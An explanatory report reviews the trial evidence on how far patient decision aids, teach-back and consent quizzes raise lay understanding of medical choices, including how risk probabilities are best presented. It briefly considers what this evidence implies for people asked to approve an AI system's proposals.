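# Patient decision aids and teach-back: how far they raise lay understanding, and whether similar tools could help people approve AI proposals

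## What the tools are and how understanding is measured

Patient decision aids and teach-back help patients understand a medical proposal before they agree to it. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or web tool that describes the decision to be made, gives the evidence on each option's benefits and harms, and helps people work out what matters to them. In teach-back, a clinician asks the patient to explain in her own words what she has heard, corrects her mistakes and asks again. Researchers have tested both in randomized trials, where chance determines who gets the tool.

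A woman with early-stage breast cancer may have to choose between having only the tumor removed (lumpectomy), followed by radiation, and having the whole breast removed (mastectomy). On average, women live equally long after either operation. According to *Measuring decision quality* (Sepucha, Belkora and colleagues, 2012), the options differ in how the breast will look, the need for radiation, the likelihood of a second operation and the risk that cancer returns in the same place.

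A decision aid would lay those differences out for her. Durand, Yen and colleagues (2018), in *What matters most*, describe two that surgeons use during the consultation. The Option Grid is a one-page table comparing the operations, and the Picture Option Grid presents the same evidence with images and simpler text. Patients can also read or watch an aid before the appointment. Either way, the aid does not replace the conversation with the surgeon.

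Teach-back would check the woman's understanding of what she was told in the conversation. If she explained that she wanted a mastectomy because it would help her live longer, a nurse would correct her and ask again. Teach-back adds no information of its own, so it wouldn't make up for a surgeon's failure to mention radiation.

A consent quiz comes later, when the patient is about to sign the consent form. She answers a few questions about the operation, and staff see which ones she got wrong. In the more demanding version, called teach-to-goal, staff explain the points she missed and repeat the questions until she answers them all correctly or reaches a limit on attempts. Quizzes and teach-back are both comprehension checks, which test a person's understanding before they agree.

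Law and medical ethics require informed consent before surgery or research so that the decision stays with the patient. She must be capable of deciding, be free from pressure, and understand what the clinicians propose, its main risks and the alternatives. Her signature is weak evidence that she understands. Applied Clinical Trials' *Informed Consent* (2004), a trade journal article, put the average American clinical trial form at about 2,000 words, before new privacy rules lengthened it, and counted up to 26 elements that a form might have to explain. Studies of comprehension often used only 10 or 20 questions, so even a perfect score could leave some of the required elements untested.

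### Which decisions the aids are for, and what they must contain

Researchers call a choice like this woman's preference-sensitive. Medicine offers no single "correct" option, as *The Meaning of Screening* puts it, and which operation is better for her depends on how she weighs the consequences. A hospital's mastectomy rate therefore cannot show whether its patients chose well.

Clinicians may also guess wrongly about what a patient cares about. According to *Decision Quality*, a page from Mass General, the hospital group that designs many of these measures, 71% of clinicians in early surveys put keeping the breast among the top three concerns for this decision, against 7% of patients. The size of that gap is doubtful, because when Sepucha and colleagues later surveyed 440 patients, at least 30% picked keeping the breast from a list of goals.

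Anyone can print a leaflet and call it a decision aid, and a poorly made one may steer patients. The International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS) Collaboration, which researchers, practitioners and others founded in 2003, publishes criteria to guard against this. Its original checklist had 74 items. The current version, which Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, reported in June 2026, has 71, and 202 people from 26 countries voted on the changes. Stacey, Volk and colleagues (2025), in *International Patient Decision Aid Standards Update (IPDAS 5.0)*, list seven criteria that a tool must meet to count as a decision aid at all:

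- it describes the health condition;
- it states the decision;
- it identifies the people it is for;
- it lists the options, including doing nothing where that is relevant;
- it gives the benefits of each option;
- it gives the harms of each option;
- it either prompts patients to consider which of these matter most to them, or describes what living with the consequences is like.

Ten further criteria are essential for limiting bias, though three of them apply only to screening tests. They include balanced presentation, use of the best available evidence, a publication date and a plain statement of funding. The remaining 54 criteria are desirable but not essential.

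Giving the chance of each outcome is optional, so a leaflet without any numbers can meet every mandatory criterion. The 2025 vote also moved the description of uncertainty around probabilities out of the essential group. Evidence that the aid improves understanding is optional, and so is funding from a source with no stake in the choice. The label "decision aid" therefore covers products of quite different strength, which matters when reviewers pool their results. Whatever their strength, decision aids do not advise people to choose one option over another, according to *Ten years of the International Patient Decision Aid Standards Collaboration*.

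### Four outcomes and a sample question for each

The IPDAS Collaboration recommends judging an aid on the decision process (whether patients felt informed, were clear about their values and took part) and on decision quality (whether the choice was informed and matched those values). The rest of this report relies mainly on four outcomes.

The knowledge score is the share of factual questions a person answers correctly, on a scale from 0 to 100. One question in Massachusetts General Hospital's *Decision Quality Worksheet for Breast Cancer Surgery* (2010) is whether women with early breast cancer live longer on average after a mastectomy, after a lumpectomy and radiation, or about equally long after either. In the survey by Sepucha and colleagues, 57% of patients and 96% of clinicians knew that there is no difference. Patients averaged 53 on the whole test and clinicians 88. Healthy women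 averaged 49, not significantly lower than the patients, but the patients answered about two and a half years after their decision and may have forgotten a good deal.

Knowledge scores are good for comparing two groups who took the same test, but they are a much weaker measure of whether either group knew enough. A score of 53 does not mean that someone knows 53% of what she needs to know. The designers removed two questions because they were too easy, which alone lowers the average. The answer key also reflects a judgment about the evidence. Only 77% of the clinicians gave the keyed answer to the question of whether cancer returns to the treated breast more often after lumpectomy.

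Accurate risk perception means giving a probability that falls within the range the study counts as correct. The *Breast Cancer Surgery Decision Quality Instrument User Guide* (Sepucha and Feibelmann, 2013) includes this question: if 100 women have a lumpectomy and radiation, about how many will have cancer come back in the treated breast within ten years? Answers from 5 to 15 count as correct; for mastectomy, the range is 2 to 10. These figures date from 2013 and are not current estimates. Because the ranges overlap, a woman who answers 8 for both operations is marked correct both times, even though she has missed the difference in risk between them.

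The width of the accepted range matters in other studies too. O'Connor (1995), in *User Manual*, a guide to measuring realistic expectations, offers bands about 20 points wide for the lifetime risk of hip fracture and much narrower ones for the risk of breast cancer in women taking the drug tamoxifen. For the risk of infection from a blood transfusion, the choices run from one in ten to one in ten million. Each correct choice counts as one accurate answer, even though the questions require different degrees of precision.

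Felt understanding is how well informed people say they are. Most trials measure it with the Decisional Conflict Scale, a questionnaire about how uncertain people are over a choice and why. The scale's *User Manual* (O'Connor, 1993) lists three statements in its "informed" part, which say that the patient knows the available options, the benefits of each, and the risks and side effects of each. Patients answer each statement on a scale from 0 ("strongly agree") to 4 ("strongly disagree"). The average answer is multiplied by 25 to give a score from 0 (feeling extremely well informed) to 100 (feeling extremely uninformed), so moving one step on one statement shifts the score by about 8 points.

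Those three statements don't test whether she is right. A woman who is wrongly certain that mastectomy will lengthen her life can still score 0, the best possible score. Although one can't replace the other, felt and tested understanding do tend to go together. O'Connor cites a study in which people were three times more likely to fail a knowledge test for each extra unit of decisional conflict.

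Values-choice congruence means being informed and choosing the option that fits what one says matters most. A typical question is how important it is to the patient to keep her breast, from 0 to 10. She also rates removing the breast for peace of mind and avoiding radiation. The simplest check is whether she got the operation she says she wanted. A more elaborate one uses a statistical model, fitted to the operations that earlier patients had, to predict her choice from her ratings. In the version that Sepucha and Feibelmann give, rounded here, the calculation is:

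log-odds of mastectomy = −5.27 + 0.59 (if the cancer is stage II) − 0.24 × keep breast + 0.63 × remove breast for peace of mind + 0.21 × avoid radiation

A woman with stage I cancer who rates these goals 9, 2 and 3 has a predicted chance of mastectomy below 1%, so a lumpectomy counts as a match. If she rated them 2, 9 and 6, the predicted chance would be about three in four, and a mastectomy would count as a match.

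The weakness of this method is that the model learns which treatments fit patients' values from the treatments patients received. If surgeons had steered women with certain worries toward mastectomy, the surgeons' influence would appear in the model as the women's own values. Matching is also a poor measure of understanding. In the 2012 survey, 89% of patients had the operation the model predicted, but they averaged 53 on the knowledge test. Patients who matched were no more confident in their decision than those who did not.

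This is why the stricter measure requires a patient to be informed as well as matched. But the bar for "informed" is relative. Mass General often sets it at the average score of patients who have viewed a decision aid, so roughly half of the people who use an aid would fall below it. The bar also reflects what aids usually achieve, which may be less than patients need to make a good decision.

### Recognition and recall

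Most knowledge tests are multiple choice, so they measure whether patients can recognize the right answer. Teach-back and other open questions require patients to produce the answer themselves, so they measure recall, which is usually harder. A woman comparing two operations may recognize "there is no difference" as the right answer on a test and still be unable to tell her sister why she chose one over the other.

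Guessing raises multiple-choice scores further. According to Applied Clinical Trials, a person who knows nothing will average 50% on true-false questions, 33% with three options and 25% with four. Someone who knows half the answers on a three-option test and guesses the rest will average 67%. Blind guessing also shrinks the difference between groups, because the group that knows less guesses on more questions. On a three-option test, a 15-point gap in what people know would appear as a 10-point gap in scores.

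Small scoring rules have similar effects. In the 2012 survey, "I am not sure" counted as wrong, and 30% of patients chose it on the survival question. The designers later dropped that option because they preferred to make people guess. If those patients had guessed at random among the other three answers, the share getting the question right would have risen from 57% to about 67% with no gain in understanding.

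Open questions have faults too. Someone has to judge whether a loose paraphrase is good enough, and a patient who understands may explain badly. Written tests of either kind can also understate what poor readers know, because those readers may not understand the question.

### The statistical terms

Most trials of decision aids compare them with usual care. Cochrane, which publishes the main review of these trials, defines usual care in its summary *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions* as general information, a risk assessment, a summary of clinical guidelines, a placebo such as a leaflet on another topic, or nothing.

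A mean difference is one group's average score minus the other's, in the units of the test. If one group averages 70 points and the other 60, the mean difference is 10 points. When trials use different tests, reviewers divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread, to get a standardized mean difference. Patients' scores in the 2012 survey had a standard deviation of about 22 points, so a 10-point difference would be a standardized difference of a little under 0.5.

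A risk ratio compares how often something happens in two groups. If 40 in 100 people give an accurate probability with an aid, compared with 20 in 100 without one, the risk ratio is 2. It would also be 2 if the numbers were 4 and 2, so a ratio means little unless you also know the rate without the aid.

A 95% confidence interval is a range around a result that shows how precise the result is. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true value. When the interval for a mean difference includes 0, or the interval for a risk ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect.

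Certainty of evidence is the reviewers' rating (high, moderate, low or very low) of how far to trust a pooled result. Reviewers lower it for problems such as flawed trials, conflicting findings or too little data. Cochrane rates certainty as high for knowledge but moderate for values-choice congruence, because few of the trials measured congruence.

Someone asked to approve an AI system's proposal will often know much less than the system, just as a patient consenting to surgery often knows much less than the surgeon. Approval is meaningful if the approver would probably have refused a proposal that was bad by their own standards. The medical trials measure how far explanation and checking can bring lay people toward the understanding this requires.

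## Pooled trials of decision aids against usual care

One review collects most of the trial evidence on decision aids, and a changing team of researchers has updated it for more than twenty years. The first version, in 1999, covered 17 randomized trials. The latest, *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), covers 209 trials with 107,698 participants.

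Every trial compared an aid with usual care, and together the trials covered 71 decisions. The most common subject was treatment for heart and circulation problems (22 trials), followed by screening for colorectal cancer (17), screening for prostate cancer (15) and treatment for breast cancer (15). The reviewers averaged the results with a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between trials. Because the average covers many different aids, a particular aid may do much better or worse.

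The reviewers judged that 34 of the 209 trials had a high risk of bias on at least one point. They could not judge many others because the published reports left out details. Blinding (keeping patients and staff unaware of who got the aid) was unclear in 161 trials, and selective reporting of outcomes was unclear in 100. Blinding is difficult in these trials because patients know whether they have watched a video about their options. It matters most when patients are asked how they feel. A woman who knows that she received special help may say she feels better informed, but that knowledge won't help her answer a factual question, such as how often cancer returns after a lumpectomy.

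### The main results

The table gives the pooled results and those from the previous edition, which Stacey, Légaré and colleagues (2017) published under the same title. A minus sign or a risk ratio below 1 means the score or rate was lower with an aid.

| Outcome | 2024 result (95% confidence interval) | Trials (people) | Certainty | 2017 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge score | +11.90 points (10.60 to 13.19) | 107 (25,492) | High | +13.27 |
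| Accurate risk perception | Risk ratio 1.94 (1.61 to 2.34) | 25 (7,796) | High | 2.10 |
| Values-choice congruence | Risk ratio 1.75 (1.44 to 2.13) | 21 (9,377) | Moderate | 2.06 |
| Feeling uninformed | −10.02 points (−12.31 to −7.74) | 58 (12,104) | High | −9.28 |
| Feeling unclear about values | −7.86 points (−9.69 to −6.02) | 55 (11,880) | High | −8.81 |
| Leaving the decision to the clinician | Risk ratio 0.72 (0.59 to 0.88) | 21 (4,348) | High | 0.68 |
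| Regret about the decision | −1.23 points (−3.05 to 0.59) | 22 (3,707) | High | Not pooled |
| Consultation length, aid used beforehand | −2.97 minutes (−7.84 to 1.90) | 5 (420) | Not given | Not pooled |
| Consultation length, aid used during the visit | +1.50 minutes (0.79 to 2.20) | 8 (2,702) | Not given | Not pooled |

People who used decision aids scored higher on knowledge tests and felt better informed. The 10-point drop in feeling uninformed equals a little more than one step on one of the questionnaire's three statements, such as moving from "agree" to "strongly agree". Fewer people left the decision to their clinician. The American Academy of Family Physicians, in its summary of the review, put that reduction at 6.9 percentage points, or one person for every 15 who use an aid.

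The aids took little of the clinicians' time. Visits ran a minute and a half longer when clinician and patient went through the aid together. When patients used it beforehand, visit length did not clearly differ, but those data come from only 420 people and are compatible with visits anywhere from eight minutes shorter to two minutes longer.

Decision aids hardly changed regret. Regret is a weak measure of understanding, since most patients never learn how the other option would have turned out, and it can change independently of knowledge. In a 2013 trial by Lam and colleagues, included in the 2017 edition, women who used an aid for breast cancer surgery averaged 61 on the knowledge test and the others averaged 59, a difference that chance could easily produce. Ten months after surgery, the women who had used the aid reported less regret, averaging 20 out of 100 against 25 for the others.

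### How much people understood in the end

To judge how much people ended up knowing, one needs to know where they started. An evidence bulletin on the 2024 review, published that August, puts the average knowledge score under usual care at 55.6. Adding the pooled gain gives about 67.5 with an aid, so people who used one still missed about a third of the questions. The share of the distance to a perfect score that the aids closed is:

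(67.5 − 55.6) / (100 − 55.6) = 11.9 / 44.4 ≈ 27%

The confidence interval for the gain translates into a range of about 24% to 30%.

Blind guessing shrinks the raw difference between groups but doesn't change the share of the gap to a perfect score that decision aids close. If people guessed whenever they didn't know the answer on a three-option test, scores of 55.6 and 67.5 would mean that they knew about 33% of the answers without an aid and 51% with one. The gain would be 18 points instead of 12, but it would still close 27% of that gap. The calculation can't show whether a perfect score is the right target.

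According to the bulletin, 281 in 1,000 people perceived risks accurately under usual care, compared with 532 in 1,000 with an aid. For making an informed choice in line with one's values (values-choice congruence), the figures are 295 and 481. Aids therefore produced large gains, but almost half of the people who used one still got the probabilities wrong, and slightly more than half did not make an informed choice that matched their values. Some of the remaining errors about probabilities may come from how aids present numbers, which researchers have studied separately.

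These rates don't match the risk ratios exactly. Multiplying 281 by 1.94 gives 545, not 532, and multiplying 295 by 1.75 gives 516, not 481. This is probably because the bulletin's rates are simple totals, with everyone who gave an accurate answer divided by everyone who was asked. The risk ratio is a weighted average of the ratios in separate trials, so a few trials with very low rates under usual care can pull it up. The gap is larger in the 2017 tables. Adding up all the patients in those trials gives a congruence rate of 511 in 1,000 with an aid, but Stacey and colleagues printed 595, which they got by multiplying the usual-care rate by the risk ratio. The simple totals are closer to what happened to the people in the trials.

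A risk ratio can also make a poor result look impressive. In a trial of an aid for emergency patients with chest pain, 24 of 101 people who used it judged their risk accurately, compared with 1 of 103 under usual care. The risk ratio is 24, the highest in the 2017 edition, yet three-quarters of the people who used the aid were wrong. The lowest ratio, 1.12, came from a trial on genetic testing for breast cancer, in which 74% of women who used the aid were accurate, compared with 66% of the others.

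The congruence result needs more caution. Eight of the ten trials pooled in 2017 used a measure that counts people as informed if they score above the midpoint of the knowledge scale, and also requires them to act in line with their attitudes. The knowledge threshold is low enough that the average person under usual care in the 2024 review would pass it. In six other trials that checked only whether choices matched values, aids made no overall difference.

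Aids may therefore raise congruence mainly by helping more people reach the required level of knowledge. In one trial of an aid about drugs that prevent breast cancer, 53% of the women who used it made an informed choice that fit their values, compared with 6% under usual care. Yet the two groups did not differ in how many women took the drugs. The aid seems to have mostly changed what the women knew, with little effect on their decisions.

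### Why the average hides large differences

Across the 107 trials that contributed to the knowledge result in 2024, average scores under usual care ranged from 27.0 to 89.9. The gain with decision aids was statistically significant in 82 of them. The 2017 edition lists the scores for each of its 52 trials, where differences ranged from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 33. The difference was below 10 points in 21 trials and 20 points or more in 13.

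These six trials from that edition show the range:

| Decision | Usual care | With an aid | Gain in points | Share of the distance to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment for tooth decay | 27.0 | 60.0 | 33.0 | 45% |
| Colon cancer screening | 31.3 | 53.8 | 22.5 | 33% |
| Breast cancer surgery | 59.0 | 61.0 | 2.0 | 5% |
| Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation | 62.4 | 62.9 | 0.6 | 1% |
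| Radioactive iodine for thyroid cancer | 78.0 | 97.0 | 19.0 | 86% |
| Root canal treatment | 85.2 | 92.6 | 7.4 | 50% |

The root canal aid added a third as many points as the colon screening aid, but it closed half of the remaining gap to a perfect score. People who used the colon screening aid still averaged only 54. Aid users averaged 80 or more in only 12 of the 52 trials, and above 90 in only three. Those three trials were small, with 29, 32 and 37 people in the aid groups. Near-perfect averages are therefore possible, but larger trials have not shown that an aid can produce them routinely.

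In the atrial fibrillation trial, Thomson and colleagues (2007) tested a computerized aid that doctors and patients used together. It included a standard gamble, an exercise in which people state what risk of a bad outcome they would accept to avoid a given state of health. The 18 visits that the researchers timed typically lasted 44 minutes with the aid and 21 without it. Patients in the two groups scored almost the same on the knowledge test. But among those who weren't yet taking the blood thinner warfarin, 4 of 16 started it after using the aid, compared with 15 of 16 whose doctors followed practice guidelines.

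An aid can therefore change decisions a great deal without raising test scores. The gamble may have helped patients see what mattered to them, which a factual test would not measure. It may also have confused them or put them off the drug. The knowledge scores don't show which of these happened, and 32 patients are too few for a firm conclusion.

In the 2017 edition, 93% of the variation in knowledge results among trials went beyond what chance would produce (a measure called I²). As a rough forecast from that edition's estimates, the true effect of a new aid of the same general kind would probably be between 0 and 26 points. That range is far wider than the confidence interval for the average effect, 11.32 to 15.23.

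Stacey and colleagues still rated the certainty of the knowledge result as high, because they judged consistency mainly by whether the trials' effects were in the same direction, and nearly all were. The rating is a good reason to believe that aids usually raise knowledge, but it gives little reason to expect a gain of 12 or 13 points from any particular aid.

Some of the variation comes from the tests, since each trial could use its own. The starting level matters too. An analysis the reviewers cite found that aids improved risk perception more where fewer people had been accurate to begin with. Another, of 29 trials of treatment decisions, found that knowledge rose more when patients received the aid as part of their care than when they volunteered for a study separately from their clinician. Timing made less difference. Aids used before the visit raised knowledge by 13.77 points and aids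 used during it by 10.57, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

### Newer trials and more detailed aids

The estimates for knowledge, risk perception and congruence all became somewhat smaller between the 2017 and 2024 editions, while the amount of evidence roughly doubled. The confidence intervals for the two editions overlap, so the decline may not be real. But newer trials do seem to have been less successful at raising knowledge. The gain was significant in 46 of the 52 trials (88%) in the 2017 edition. If those results carried over unchanged, it was significant in only 36 of the 55 trials (65%) added in 2024.

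The average usual-care score fell from 56.9 to 55.6, which doesn't support the idea that ordinary patient information has improved and left less for an aid to add. The added trials were slightly smaller, which makes a real gain harder to detect, but this probably explains only part of the difference.

Trials against usual care measure the effect of giving people some tailored information when they would otherwise get little or none. They can't show whether a better aid would improve understanding much further. Trials that compare detailed aids with simple ones are more useful for that. The 2014 edition of *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* included both kinds of trial. Aids raised knowledge by 13.34 points over usual care (95% confidence interval 11.17 to 15.51), and detailed aids raised it by about 5.5 points over simple ones.

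The extra detail helped, but less than half as much as having an aid at all. This looks more like diminishing returns than a fixed ceiling. The two figures come from different sets of trials, so adding them together would not give the full effect of a detailed aid. In 2017 the reviewers narrowed the review's focus by removing 28 trials that compared detailed and simple aids. The later editions therefore have more data on whether aids work, but none on how much the extra detail helps.

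### Cancer decisions and the way an aid is delivered

A newer review, *Effects of Decision Aids on Decision Knowledge, Conflict, and Satisfaction Among Patients* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), covers only cancer. It pooled 30 trials with 4,303 people. Fifteen of the trials measured knowledge, and the standardized mean difference was 0.91 (interval 0.49 to 1.33). If scores spread as widely as in the breast surgery survey by Sepucha and colleagues, where the standard deviation was about 22 points, this would be a gain of about 20 points, well above the Cochrane average. Aids reduced decisional conflict slightly (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07) and had no clear effect on satisfaction.

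The larger figure for knowledge is an unreliable estimate of what cancer patients gain. I² was 95%, and Chen and colleagues rated the certainty as low. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished. Their correction added 15 hypothetical missing trials to the 15 real ones, yet the confidence interval barely moved. Doubling the number of trials to make up for missing bad results should probably have moved it more, so the correction offers little reassurance.

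They also compared ways of delivering an aid. The standardized differences in knowledge were:

- 2.43 for web-based aids (1.22 to 3.64);
- 0.54 for mixed formats, such as a video followed by a booklet (0.34 to 0.74);
- 0.47 for brochures (0.07 to 0.87).

The web-based interval starts at 1.22, above the top of the other two, so Chen and colleagues are wrong to write that the three intervals overlap substantially and give no clear evidence of a difference.

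Even so, the comparison is weak evidence that web-based aids teach people more. The trials did not randomize patients between a website and a brochure. They also differed in their tests, patients and cancers, any of which could explain the gap. The effect size of 2.43 is also suspiciously large. With a standard deviation of 22 points, it would mean a gain of 53 points, which is impossible for people who start at the usual average of 55.6.

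Standardizing the scores may be part of the problem. The web-based thyroid cancer aid in the table above raised the average score from 78 to 97. Scores in that trial varied little, so the 19-point gain becomes a standardized difference of about 1.9. In a trial about referral for a lung transplant, scores varied much more, and a larger gain of 25 points becomes a standardized difference of only about 1.0. A format can therefore look better than others because researchers tested it on groups whose scores happened to vary little.

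Web-based aids had more modest effects in a review of a single decision, whether to have breast reconstruction after a mastectomy. *Assessing the Content and Effect of Web-Based Decision Aids* (Yu, Gong and colleagues, 2024) covered seven trials with 579 women. The aids improved knowledge and lowered decisional conflict by 5.43 points (1.99 to 8.87), but had no clear effect on informed choice or regret. The evidence was again of low certainty. Most of the aids took 20 to 74 minutes to use, and they included photographs, patients' stories and exercises on values. Any advantage over a brochure could come from the extra time and content just as easily as from the web format.

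Reviewers of aids for other decisions have also been more cautious than the Cochrane team. *Decision Aids for Prostate Cancer Screening Choice*, a 2019 review of 19 trials, found that the aids seemed to help, but rated the evidence that they improve men's knowledge as low quality. These reviewers and the Cochrane team disagree mostly about how much flawed and inconsistent trials should reduce confidence in the result.

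### Tests, timing and weak comparisons

The knowledge tests favored the aids because researchers based the questions on information in the aids. People under usual care might have learned other useful things from their doctors that the tests did not measure. A correct answer also does not show that someone can apply a fact to her own case. For example, a woman may remember reading in an aid that survival is the same after either operation without realizing that this removes her main reason for wanting a mastectomy.

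Most trials also tested people soon after they had used the aid. That timing makes sense for measuring what patients knew when they decided. But many decisions take days or weeks, and the pooled scores don't show how much patients would remember when they signed a consent form.

Usual care was often a weak comparison, and sometimes meant no information at all. When a trial had more than two groups, Stacey and colleagues used the pair with the strongest contrast, which tends to make the average effect larger. Some comparisons were more demanding, such as a trial of a web-based aid for breast reconstruction that gave the other group a 56-page pamphlet. Still, much of the 12-point gain probably comes from getting clear information about the decision at all, so a clinic that already explains the options well should expect a smaller gain.

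How often people turned something down may be the outcome most relevant to meaningful approval. In the 2017 edition, people who used an aid were 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, although the confidence interval just reached no effect (risk ratio 0.86, 0.75 to 1.00). They were 12% less likely to choose a blood test for prostate cancer (0.88, 0.80 to 0.98). Better information apparently leads some people to decline procedures they would otherwise accept. In four small trials on diabetes, however, people who used an aid were 65% more likely to start a new drug (1.65, 1.06 to 2.56). The 2019 prostate review found no significant effect on screening decisions.

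These changes don't prove that people chose better. A lower rate of surgery could mean that an aid corrected false hopes or that it scared people away from an operation they would have valued. Following up with patients could show whether they got the outcomes they wanted and avoided those they feared, but no trial has measured this, according to Cochrane's *Do decision aids help people make decisions about healthcare*. Most of the trials also offered only medically reasonable options, so they didn't test whether people would spot and reject a bad one.

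The reviewers' rules for choosing trials further limit where the findings apply. The reviewers excluded studies of hypothetical choices, so the results come from patients facing real decisions, who may pay closer attention than volunteers in an experiment. The 2017 edition also excluded aids for deciding whether to enter a clinical trial and materials for obtaining informed consent to a single recommended option.

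This last exclusion matters a great deal for AI proposals. A decision aid sets out the alternatives, so a patient can learn about each one by comparing it with the others. Someone approving an AI system's plan will often see only that plan and the system's reasons for recommending it. She can refuse, as a patient can refuse an operation, but she may not be told what else could be done. The closest medical evidence for her situation comes from studies of consent, which the Cochrane averages leave out.

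## Experiments on how risks are presented

Many people still misjudge probabilities after using a decision aid. Psychologists have tested how much presentation matters by showing people the same figures as percentages, counts or pictures and checking what they understood. *Evidence on Methods for Communicating Health-Related Probabilities* (Zikmund-Fisher, Benda and Ancker, 2025) collected 1,119 findings from 316 papers and compared them with the advice in the decision aid standards. That advice comes from *Current Best Practice for Presenting Probabilities in Patient Decision Aids* (Bonner, Trevena and colleagues, 2021), a review by nine experts published with a companion article on more advanced topics.

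### Why people misread probabilities

A percentage alone doesn't show which group it describes. Bonner and colleagues give the example of a doctor who tells a patient that the antidepressant fluoxetine carries a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The patient may expect trouble in 30% of her own sexual encounters, when the figure means that 30 to 50 of every 100 patients have a problem. Naming the group ("of 100 people who take this drug") removes the ambiguity.

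Presenting risks as counts also causes mistakes. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 article on the risk of broken bones, describes denominator neglect, in which people notice how many are affected and overlook how many there are in total. As a result, 10 out of 100 can seem different from 1 out of 10. People may also judge a risk by how frightening the outcome is and pay little attention to its probability.

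Risks are easier to compare when they share a denominator. A reader comparing "1 in 20" with "1 in 25" has to remember that the bigger number means the smaller risk, whereas 5 in 100 is plainly more than 4 in 100. Bonner and colleagues advise using the same denominator throughout and note that people understand and remember small denominators such as 100 better than large ones such as 10,000. These two pieces of advice conflict when a treatment has a common benefit and a rare harm. If a harm affects 3 people in 1,000, the writer must either use 1,000 as the denominator for every figure or report the harm as 0.3 people in 100.

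They also advise against the "1 in x" format altogether, because it makes risks seem slightly larger than the same risks in other formats.

### A screening result worked out in two ways

Conditional probabilities, which give the chance of one thing when another is true, are the hardest figures to understand. For example, most women with breast cancer have a positive mammogram, but that doesn't mean most women with a positive mammogram have the disease.

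A standard example, given in *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* and scaled down here to 1,000 women, shows how far apart the two can be. The figures are for illustration and are not current estimates of how well mammography works. In percentages, the information is:

- 1% of the women who attend screening have breast cancer (the base rate);
- a woman with breast cancer has an 80% chance of a positive mammogram (the sensitivity);
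- a woman without breast cancer has a 9.6% chance of a positive mammogram (the false-alarm rate).

To find the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has cancer, the reader needs Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. She multiplies the sensitivity by the base rate, multiplies the false-alarm rate by the share of women without cancer, and divides the first product by the sum of both:

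(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.096 × 0.99) = 0.008 / 0.103 ≈ 7.8%

In counts, the same information describes a single group of women:

- of 1,000 women who attend screening, 10 have breast cancer;
- of those 10 women, 8 have a positive mammogram;
- of the other 990 women, 95 also have a positive mammogram.

Altogether 103 women have a positive mammogram, and 8 of them have cancer:

8 / (8 + 95) = 8 / 103 ≈ 7.8%

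The counts are easier to use because they already include the base rate. The 8 and the 95 come from the same 1,000 women, so the reader can add them. The 80% and the 9.6% describe groups of 10 and 990 women, so the reader has to weight each percentage by the size of its group before comparing them. A reader who forgets to do this may answer 80%, or may compare 80 with 9.6 and conclude that the chance of cancer is about 89%.

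Psychologists call counts of this kind natural frequencies. The term covers only counts that follow one group of people through each step. "80 of 100 women with cancer and 96 of 1,000 women without it test positive" doesn't qualify because it describes two separate groups, so readers still have to factor in the base rate, as they would with percentages.

### How many people still get it wrong

More people solve Bayesian reasoning problems when the information is given as natural frequencies instead of probabilities, but most still fail. McDowell and Jacobs (2016) gave an early account of their meta-analysis, which then covered 90 effects from 30 papers, in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* The full 2017 version found that on average 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies, as reported in *Why Can Only 24% Solve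 Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018).

Weber and colleagues found that many people who went wrong had turned the counts back into percentages. They suggest this happens because schools teach students to calculate with probabilities, and students then use that familiar method even when a simpler one is available.

The wording around the numbers also matters. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults from the general population, mostly on medical screening. With earlier researchers' wording, only 1% to 4% of people solved the problem from natural frequencies, no better than with percentages. They then made clear which group each number described, simplified the sentences, and told readers that the people with false alarms came "in addition to" those with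 correct positive results. The share who answered correctly rose, but only to between 10% and 28%.

In one experiment, participants also received the equivalent sum without a story, and 87% got it right, so arithmetic was not the main obstacle. Clearer wording alone was not enough. When Sirota and colleagues used it with counts from separate groups, 4% succeeded, compared with 23% for natural frequencies.

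Results also depend on who is answering. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students solved 7% of problems with probabilities and 45% with natural frequencies. *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism* reports that 21% of 160 gynecologists could work out the meaning of a positive mammogram from conditional probabilities, and 87% could after training in how to translate these into natural frequencies. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the type of problem. In a study of Down syndrome screening that Sirota and colleagues cite, no midwife gave the correct answer.

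These failure rates overstate how often patients would misread a good decision aid, because the experiments made people calculate an answer that an aid can state directly, such as "Of 103 women with a positive mammogram, 8 have cancer." Bonner and colleagues advise writers to do the math for their readers wherever they can. The experiments are a better guide to what happens when people have to combine the figures themselves.

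### Single risks and pictures

The case for counts is weaker for a single risk, such as the chance of a side effect. Readers don't have to factor in a base rate, so "10%" and "10 in 100" take about the same effort to understand. Bonner and colleagues accept either format if the writer names the group and the time period, but they note that people tend to see a risk as larger when it is given as a count, especially if they are less comfortable with numbers.

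The best format also depends on what the reader has to do. Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, reviewed 35 studies in which people compared two probabilities. They found strong evidence that people calculate a difference more easily from counts out of 100 than from percentages or "1 in x". But in a large study by Woloshin and Schwartz, people who read a table of drug effects answered questions about the differences better with percentages than with counts. Showing both formats was also worse than showing percentages alone, perhaps because there was more to read.

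Icon arrays show a risk as a grid, usually of 100 small figures, with the affected ones in a different color. A 10% risk appears as 10 colored figures among 90 plain ones. This makes the denominator hard to ignore, as long as the designer includes the plain figures. Benda and colleagues found strong evidence that adding graphics to numbers makes differences easier to calculate, but the evidence on whether icon arrays work better than tables is inconsistent. Tait and colleagues found in one study that people answered questions best with icon arrays, and in another that they did best with a table of counts. People also tend to prefer bar charts to icon arrays.

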